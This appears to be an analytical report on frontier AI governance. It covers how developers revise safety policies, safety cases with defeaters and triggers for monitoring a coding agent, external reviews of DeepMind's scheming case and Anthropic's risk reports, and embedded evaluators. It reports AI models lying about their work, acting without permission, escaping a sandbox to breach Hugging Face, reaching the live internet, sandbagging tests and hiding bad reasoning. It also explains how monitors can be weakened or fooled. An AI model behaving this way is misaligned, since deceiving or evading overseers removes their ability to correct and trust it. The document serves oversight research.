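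OpenAI's exception has stricter conditions, and the duty to announce it would at least let outsiders object. But if several companies had the same clause, each could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer and truthfully say that it was more protective than that developer.

Version 3.0 replaced a much firmer promise in the original 2023 policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's fuller argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the company would lose its influence and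 its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admitted that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable, but competitors existed in 2023 too. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that if the commitment had depended on other companies all along, Anthropic could have written it that way.

In exchange, Anthropic required itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are as bad. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic can still use the competitor argument, but these duties make it harder to do so quietly.

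### One document for the law and another for the company

By 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both called for developers to publish how they manage severe risks. OpenAI had already published its Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it wrote a second framework for this purpose. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under the Californian law and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" and said the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

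Each document covers something the other leaves out. The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is the newer document and the legal one, also covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". Harmful manipulation is similar to persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the definition of severe harm.

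The Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment more broadly than the Frontier Governance Framework does. It applies to significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI plans no release. The Frontier Governance Framework's risk assessments cover externally deployed models. They cover internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks that come from getting around oversight. These assessments seem not to cover the risk that an employee misuses an unreleased model, although OpenAI lists separate security measures against insiders.

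OpenAI can fairly say that its voluntary practices go beyond what the law requires. But its broadest promises about internal use are in the document it didn't write for regulators.

Anthropic also covers its legal duties under SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the AI companies, argued on his blog thezvi that this showed Anthropic would write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". That may be too harsh, since each law defines catastrophic risk in its own way, and a company that operates in several jurisdictions might need separate documents even if it had nothing to hide. But a regulator who wants to know what a developer has promised now has to read at least two documents and check which one covers the model in question.

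### Honest revisions and costly delays

Companies do learn things that justify changing a rule. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it extended the interval between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the capability didn't need the stricter protections it had planned. The same revision added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. Anthropic (2026) likewise presented version 3.0 as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

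Some revisions have tightened the policy. Anthropic's list of changes shows that version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A company that only wanted to escape its commitments would have had no reason to do this.

Developers have also accepted delays. In late September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it hoped to use the same base model for later releases. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on thezvi, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as normal business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. He was probably right about that, but it makes the episode weaker evidence, because few customers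 want an agent that lies about its work, and OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety policy may have favoured the same decision.

Anthropic's delay is a harder test, because it affected a model that didn't exist yet. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and he promised a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that the company had moved dozens of employees to this work and was moving more than a hundred others. Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of an advanced model for more testing, according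 to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, so its caution wasn't limited to customer products.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The delay's cost is also hard to judge. Anthropic's shares, listed 11 days earlier, closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds were due to buy the stock that day anyway. Six weeks matters in an industry where the leaders are a few months apart, so the delay is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down voluntarily, though not that the written policy would have forced it to. Amodei presented the decision as a choice to hold the company to a higher standard, and outsiders can't predict the next such choice from the policy's text.

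### Telling revision from evasion

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company changed a rule, but they can usually see the reasons it gave, whether the rule became stricter or looser, who approved the change and when.

Stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, because a company evading its rule would also give good ones. They are stronger evidence when they concern the danger itself and someone can check them. For example, Anthropic claimed that a capability turned out not to need strict protections, and other researchers can test whether models at that level are dangerous. "Competitors are blazing ahead" mainly explains why the rule has become harder to keep. It might justify a change, but it would equally justify one by a company that had learned nothing about the risk.

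A single revision that loosens a company's rules is weak evidence of evasion. Suppose an honest company loosens its rules in half of its revisions and an evasive one does so in 90%. Starting from even odds, one loosening raises the probability of evasion to only about 64%. Five in a row would raise it to about 95%, if the revisions were independent. Real revisions are harder to count, because one document can tighten some rules and loosen others, and a simple count treats a lost promise to pause as equal to a new reporting duty. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy probably adds more than it removes, but it removed the part that could have stopped a training run.

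Approval of a rule change is a stronger check when it comes from people who don't need the launch to happen. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework go through the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leadership, which also decides on deployments. The board can intervene, but a revision doesn't need its approval in advance. OpenAI's legal department manages updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents material ones to a board committee and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary.

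It is suspicious when a company revises its rule shortly before a threshold binds, but timing alone can mislead. The company knows most about the threshold at that point, so honest revisions will tend to cluster there too. It would help to know which rule the company applies to the model already awaiting release. If it has learned something about how to manage such models, it can often hold that one to the old rule and apply the new rule from the next model onward. A company that changes the rule two days before releasing a model should at least publish what the old rule would have required.

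## Whether a case can foresee its own misuse

A company that loosens a rule just before a launch has usually seen the pressure coming for months. The people writing its safety case have probably seen it too, since anyone who works there knows most of the ways staff cut corners. Before launch, they can include these shortcuts in the case as doubts about the organisation and agree on what happens if a doubt turns out to be right.

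To plan for misuse, the people writing a safety case state its organisational premise precisely enough that it could turn out false, then list its defeaters, the possible reasons to doubt it. For each defeater, they name the evidence that would answer it and set a trigger, a limit that suspends the case if crossed. A suspended case no longer justifies running the system, so the firm has to switch the system off or restrict it until someone repairs the argument.

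*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes doubts about organisations in its checklist of defeaters. For example, developers may be reluctant to shut a system down, in which case even a fast alarm would be little use, and evaluators working under pressure may be biased.

### The one-hour premise

"Staff act on alerts within an hour" is too vague to test. Suppose the coding-agent firm's staff answer 90% of alerts in 20 minutes, and the other 10%, which arrive at night, in three hours. The average is 36 minutes, so the firm could report that it keeps its promise, though it breaks it on every alert at night. A better premise would be that on every shift, someone with the authority to stop the agent reads each alert and decides what to do within an hour.

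Staff could still keep that promise by loosening the monitor until few alerts arrive. The firm might deal with this and other doubts as follows (the limits are invented):

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Staff loosen the monitor to cut their workload | A log of threshold changes, and a weekly test with planted harmful actions | Someone changes the threshold without a new test, or the monitor misses too many planted actions |
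| Alerts outnumber the staff | Alerts per day, compared with the 600 that staff can handle | More than 600 alerts in a day |
| Staff close alerts without reading them | A second person rechecks a random sample | More than 2 in 100 wrongly closed |
| Nobody is watching at night | Response times for each shift separately | Any shift decides fewer than 95% of its alerts within the hour |
| Managers won't let staff stop the agent | Unannounced shutdown drills on the live system | A drill takes over an hour, or a manager overrules a stop |

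Comparing the limits reveals a problem before launch. At the cautious threshold, the monitor produces about 2,100 alerts a day, 3.5 times what the staff can handle. At the looser one, it misses 40 of every 100 harmful actions. At either threshold, at least one trigger fires in the first week. The firm therefore has to hire people, improve the monitor or give the agent less to do. It could avoid that choice while it quoted January's catch rate alongside March's response times.

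The firm needs the log and the planted actions as well as the alert count, because a fall from 2,100 alerts a day to 460 could mean either that the agent has improved or that somebody has loosened the monitor.

It also has to decide how many misses are too many. Suppose it plants 50 harmful actions a week. A monitor that catches 95% of them will miss two or three in a typical week, and sometimes more by bad luck. A strict limit will occasionally suspend the case for no good reason, and a lenient one will be slow to notice when the monitor gets worse:

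| Misses out of 50 that suspend the case | False suspensions while the monitor still catches 95% | Average time to notice a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | About one in 85 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| 10 or more | About one in 6,000 weeks | About 5 weeks |

With the monitor at 85%, ten more harmful actions a day get past it than the firm promised, so under the lenient limit roughly 350 extra would get through before anyone noticed. Both limits are defensible, but a manager who picks one after seeing eight misses will probably find the lenient one more persuasive, so the firm should choose before launch and record its reasons.

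OpenAI set time limits for handling safety alerts in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good default because staff who are slow or unsure can't keep the system running by putting off a decision. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

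There is some evidence that the alarm works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an incident in September when a model in training reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its records of an attack in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an evaluation. In the replay, the new monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But the replay tested only whether the alarm would have sounded, because nobody had to stop an expensive training run in response.

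### Who looks for the doubts

The people who list a safety case's weaknesses may be the ones with the most reason to game it. For example, a manager who plans to loosen the monitor is very unlikely to suggest that as a defeater.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes what it calls a dialectical method, in which challengers explicitly aim to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. Some challengers should come from inside the company and some from outside, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

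At the coding-agent firm, a challenger might point out that the 95% catch rate predates the change in threshold. The firm could measure the rate again, change the monitor, or weaken the claim. If it measured again, the challenger could ask whether the people who tuned the monitor had already seen the planted actions. Eventually the firm would have answered each doubt or presented it to the decision-maker as a risk to accept.

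No firm can pursue every doubt, so *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests ranking doubts by how much each could reduce confidence in the main claim, how badly it could damage the logic, how likely it is to prove justified and how much work it would take to resolve. The loosened threshold would rank near the top on all four criteria because it is likely and damaging, and an engineer can check the settings in minutes. Managers' reluctance to shut the agent down is just as damaging but much harder to investigate, so a firm that ranked doubts mainly by effort would keep putting it off.

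The paper also tries estimating such probabilities with AI models. It adapts the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates and revise them over several rounds, by using language models in place of the experts. This makes the exercise easier for others to rerun than it would be with a human panel. The method seems less promising for organisational doubts, because a model estimating whether a manager will overrule the night shift has only the information that somebody at the firm has given it.

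Challengers who report to the manager they are challenging may go easy on the case, so a lot depends on how independent they are.

### Arguing that the system is dangerous

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, objects that the form of a safety case encourages confirmation bias. The Nimrod safety case is a good example. She would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

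Challengers answer much of this objection because they are looking for danger. But they usually start from someone else's argument and may inherit its blind spots. A challenger could spend a month attacking the coding-agent firm's monitor without asking about passwords in log files, because the case doesn't mention them. Having some challengers list the hazards before they see the case would help.

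Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about "epistemic effects" on researchers' own thinking. He expects that trying to write a safety case will lead them to argue for safety when they should be finding out what is true. However, Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early framework for AI safety cases, says that thinking about them improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks. It's hard to generalise from either view, and researchers under commercial pressure may react differently from people who study safety cases out of interest.

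Greenblatt also worries that researchers will build tests that go into the case if they indicate safety but change nobody's behaviour if they indicate danger. Triggers address this fairly directly because they commit the firm to a response before it knows the result, such as suspending the case after seven misses out of 50.

A more radical remedy is to commission a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe. Clymer and his co-authors briefly suggested reviewing one alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the idea. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, saying that industry authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

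That history is weaker evidence against Clymer's idea than it seems. The government refused Haddon-Cave's proposal, but he only wanted to rename the safety case, whereas Clymer and his co-authors want a second document that argues the opposite. The ministry could reasonably reject the new name and still like the second document. Its guidance already calls for people to try to refute safety cases, so it seems to accept the adversarial part of Clymer's idea.

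A risk case has its own problems. Its writers could pad it with trivial dangers, and an executive given a long safety case and a long risk case might believe whichever is better written.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and further incidents in training, OpenAI published guidelines that put some of these ideas into practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.)

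The guidelines call for written dissents. OpenAI links these to pre-mortems, exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. A good pre-mortem is a search for defeaters, and it makes disagreement easier because everyone has been told to disagree.

Several senior people would then review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the reviewers as the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews.

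Three vetoes may provide less protection than they appear to. If each approver has a 50% chance of stopping a bad run, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same briefing and want the same launch, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance could be only slightly above 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, would ideally also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management.

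OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of what agents do in storage that nobody can rewrite. The Indian Express explains that this would make it harder for agents to cover their tracks and would prevent accidental edits. The transcripts would help investigators, but they won't show that a manager changed the monitor's threshold, so the coding-agent firm would need to store its settings and approvals in the same way.

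The guidelines would also send more severe incidents to more senior people, and pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with specific thresholds for blocking a run. These are concrete triggers, though staff could satisfy the rule about alerts by acknowledging an alert and doing nothing else. Mowshowitz wants an attempt by a model to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a developer that counts only successful attempts will learn very little until a safeguard fails.

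Dissent also depends on the organisational assumption that staff will write down their doubts. At about the time it published the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this account and, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control.

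Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A colleague deciding whether to sign a dissent can't be sure either, and may stay quiet even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A developer that relies on dissents should count them and treat a long run of unanimous approvals as a defeater.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, so they wouldn't apply to the coding-agent firm's night shift or to any other use of a finished model. They are also mostly advice, even for OpenAI, until it codifies the practices in a framework it said it was working on. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because, it says, new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

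OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases, which had been an aspiration seven weeks earlier, among the processes that OpenAI has introduced. It covers research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says that a model needs a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

The wording about who checks these decisions is looser. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. A review has to happen, but apparently it needn't involve either body. Some looseness is sensible because senior people shouldn't have to approve every small test, but the post leaves someone inside the company to decide which determinations are small. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the group's review whenever, say, a model with High capabilities moves to a new stage.

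### Keeping the case up to date

A trigger works only while somebody is still reading the safety case. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the case when they start developing the system and maintain the case until they retire the system. In 2008, the safety engineer Tim Kelly was already complaining about "shelf-ware", safety cases that companies write once and put away.

Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI literature concentrates on deployment. This is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and who count design, training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss the rest of a system's life, but only briefly. They also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal for separate components, such as a "pretraining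 safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others.

Suppose, for example, that the firm penalised the coding agent during training whenever the monitor raised an alert. The agent might have learned to behave well, or to do harm that the monitor misses. A low number of alerts after launch would then be poor evidence of safety, and someone reading only the deployment case wouldn't know that. OpenAI's guidelines, which cover one stage of training, could have the same problem unless the company carries defeaters forward from each stage to the next.

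Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton et al. about safety culture. They suggest that the more capable a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it, whereas they read Hilton et al. as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only to low-capability systems.

Each side seems right about a different use of safety culture. "Our staff care about safety" is poor evidence that a very capable model won't cause a catastrophe, and a developer shouldn't be able to substitute it for technical evidence. But nearly all technical evidence depends on someone having run the tests properly and reported the bad results. The more damage a model could do, the more important it is for the developer to check that this happened. Culture therefore belongs in the safety case mainly as a source of defeaters.

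### Foreseeing kinds of gaming

People can also game triggers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in October 2026, urged people to look beyond specific rules and talk about culture. Thezvi commented on his resignation in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that determined people can game any rule and that rules won't work without a strong safety culture.

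That is probably true of determined people, but much of the gaming described so far needed little determination. At the coding-agent firm, an engineer can now loosen the monitor by changing one number. With the triggers in place, the same engineer would also have to falsify a log or interfere with the planted actions, perhaps with a colleague's help. Some people who would change the number would refuse to go that far, and those who did would leave evidence of what they knew.

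Strategies that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. OpenAI's guidelines call for a complete account of residual risks, and Mowshowitz worries about this "enumeration pattern" because a list can look complete and still omit the thing that goes wrong.

A firm can get some protection against unforeseen acts by measuring the same thing in two ways. Suppose customers notice and report one in ten of the harmful actions that the monitor misses. At the cautious threshold, the monitor misses five a day, so the firm should get three or four reports a week. If somebody weakens the monitor until it misses 40 a day, reports rise to about 28 a week, whether the person changed the threshold, retrained the monitor or exempted a large customer from it. The firm can therefore set a trigger on customer reports without having predicted how someone would weaken the monitor.

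Take four invented acts that aren't in the firm's table:

- An engineer writes a script that closes alerts within seconds. Response times look superb, but the person rechecking closed alerts finds the errors.
- Someone tunes the monitor to recognise the planted actions. It does well in the weekly test while customer reports climb.
- The firm starts counting each action as ten smaller ones, which cuts the rate of harmful actions by 90%. Customer reports stay level, and a reader who sees both figures should ask why.
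- The firm releases a new agent in June as an "update" and doesn't apply the case to it. No trigger fires, because nobody is measuring the new agent.

The firm could have caught the first three without predicting them, because each makes two measures of the same thing diverge. The fourth is evasion, and no trigger inside the case can catch it. The firm would need a control outside the case, such as a register of every agent in service and the case that covers it, kept by someone who doesn't decide what counts as an update.

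Customer reports are useful only for harms that are common and visible. Customers may never notice a copied password, and catastrophes are too rare to count. For those risks, a firm can still set triggers based on conduct, such as a skipped test, an unexplained change of threshold or an overruled veto. These will catch people who break the firm's procedures, but they won't help if the procedures themselves are wrong.

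## Outside review and governance red-teaming

Outsiders may catch problems that a firm's own triggers miss. They can review the safety case for flaws, or they can deliberately try to get round the firm's oversight to see whether anyone stops them, which is known as governance red-teaming. AI developers have allowed a fair amount of outside review since 2025, but governance red-teaming has hardly started.

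### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind said that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and "situational awareness", roughly an understanding of what it is and what is going on around it. Gemini had done badly on tests of both abilities.

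Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

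The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid copying one another. Then they checked its scope and logic, modelled the system themselves, brainstormed ways it could cause harm and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. Many of the problems listed in the final review had already come up in the first reading, especially from the more experienced reviewers, so a few days of an expert's time might provide much of the benefit.

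The reviewers had trouble telling what DeepMind was claiming. Its main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text discussed only harm from scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether the case also covered ordinary mistakes or a person misusing a scheming model. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, a company with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

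DeepMind also didn't define "severe harm". It had said in another paper that society should set the threshold. That is reasonable, but nobody can check a claim about severe harm without a threshold, so the reviewers set their own at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to make a decision. The model card, DeepMind's published summary of the model, cites it. But DeepMind describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework, so the case may only have been research. The reviewers judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind never meant it to support one. Still, a developer could exploit this ambiguity by citing a case as evidence of safety, then calling it research when somebody finds a flaw. There is no sign that DeepMind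 has done this, but developers should state which decision each published case supports.

DeepMind's argument also assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counter-examples in which people caused severe harm without needing to hide anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

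Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, and both incidents were accidents. But the CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute the assumption as written, and a scheming model might well be able to pass off sabotage as that kind of mistake.

Some of the dangers the reviewers describe would come from the organisation. Staff who rely too much on AI could gradually let their safety arrangements weaken, and a later model could take advantage. The reviewers call this organisational drift. They identified this risk by brainstorming and don't show that it is happening at Google, but DeepMind's tests of the model couldn't have detected it.

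The counter-cases attack the parts of the argument that carry the most weight:

- **The tests.** DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose, and poor results on a narrow set of tasks don't show that an ability is absent. The reviewers thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.
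- **Human oversight.** DeepMind never described in practical terms what its oversight consisted of. People get tired of alerts and trust machines too readily, and AI systems can produce more than anyone could check.
- **The organisation.** Aviation and nuclear regulators don't accept product tests alone. They also want evidence about how a company works, and DeepMind's case had almost none.

The coding-agent firm in the earlier example at least promised in writing to act within an hour. DeepMind's case also depended on people overseeing the model, but gave reviewers no comparable promise to test.

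Some of the criticism needs discounting. The reviewers saw no hazard analysis, system model or description of oversight, but DeepMind may have had all of these and not published them. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-created the method they used, and a developer that never adopted it could reasonably treat some of the departures from it as matters of format. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. A developer that published nothing would have escaped this criticism, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to publish.

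Outside review can also be too slow. DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, and a three-month review would use up most of that time. The reviewers think that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has had the closer contact that DeepMind's reviewers lacked. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which, like safety cases, argue that a given danger is small. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the danger that a model would sabotage its developer or users. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the same danger in a newer model. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)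 considered whether that newer model could automate dangerous research.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| Access | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report and other materials | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, an internal review |
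| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed that risk was very low | Agreed, but found several subclaims weak | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| What changed | Anthropic revised the report several times | METR reviewed a second version | METR expected Anthropic to correct a claim about its survey |

The most useful discovery of the 2025 review was that Anthropic might have underestimated how much its training put pressure on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but penalising bad reasoning in training may teach a model to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone reading only the published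 version could not have caught this.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no serious inconsistency, which is mildly reassuring.

METR could compare the redacted report with the full one, and it told the public that the cuts were small, justified and marked where they occurred. Between drafts of the review, significant objections fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, apparently mostly because Anthropic had dealt with them. One remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to hide bad intentions without ever writing them down.

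The May 2026 review is more critical. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results could not distinguish staff who thought the chance was 45% from staff who thought it was 1%.

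Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with those five resembles rerunning only the tests that an agent fails. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's statement was wrong.

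METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it was automating dangerous research. METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when it said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning is sound for a model already on the market, but nobody can use it to decide whether to release one.

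Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. A developer with a veto can choose which reviews appear, as it might choose which test results to report. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared.

Some pressure on reviewers is subtler and harder to notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected how METR designed the exercise and how hard it contested redactions, and that METR sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but other reviewers probably feel the same pressure and don't mention it.

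### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator who works there for months should notice things that a visitor with a list of questions would miss. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the idea to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

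OpenAI had already tried a small version. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each had one researcher at the company for three weeks in July and August. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose that it had done so.

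By late November 2026 the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; the companies were still discussing the scope of a second assessment |
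| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Four months; agreed questions, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

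Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

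OpenAI has fallen further short. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

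Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's right to use what employees say is weaker. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

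Suppose the coding-agent firm had an evaluator on these terms, and a night-shift worker told the evaluator that nobody watches the queue on Sundays. The evaluator could confirm this from the alert logs if the agreement covered them. If it covered only the model's behaviour, the evaluator would have to ask the firm to attest that a premise of its own safety case was false. The rule still protects the firm against gossip, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway.

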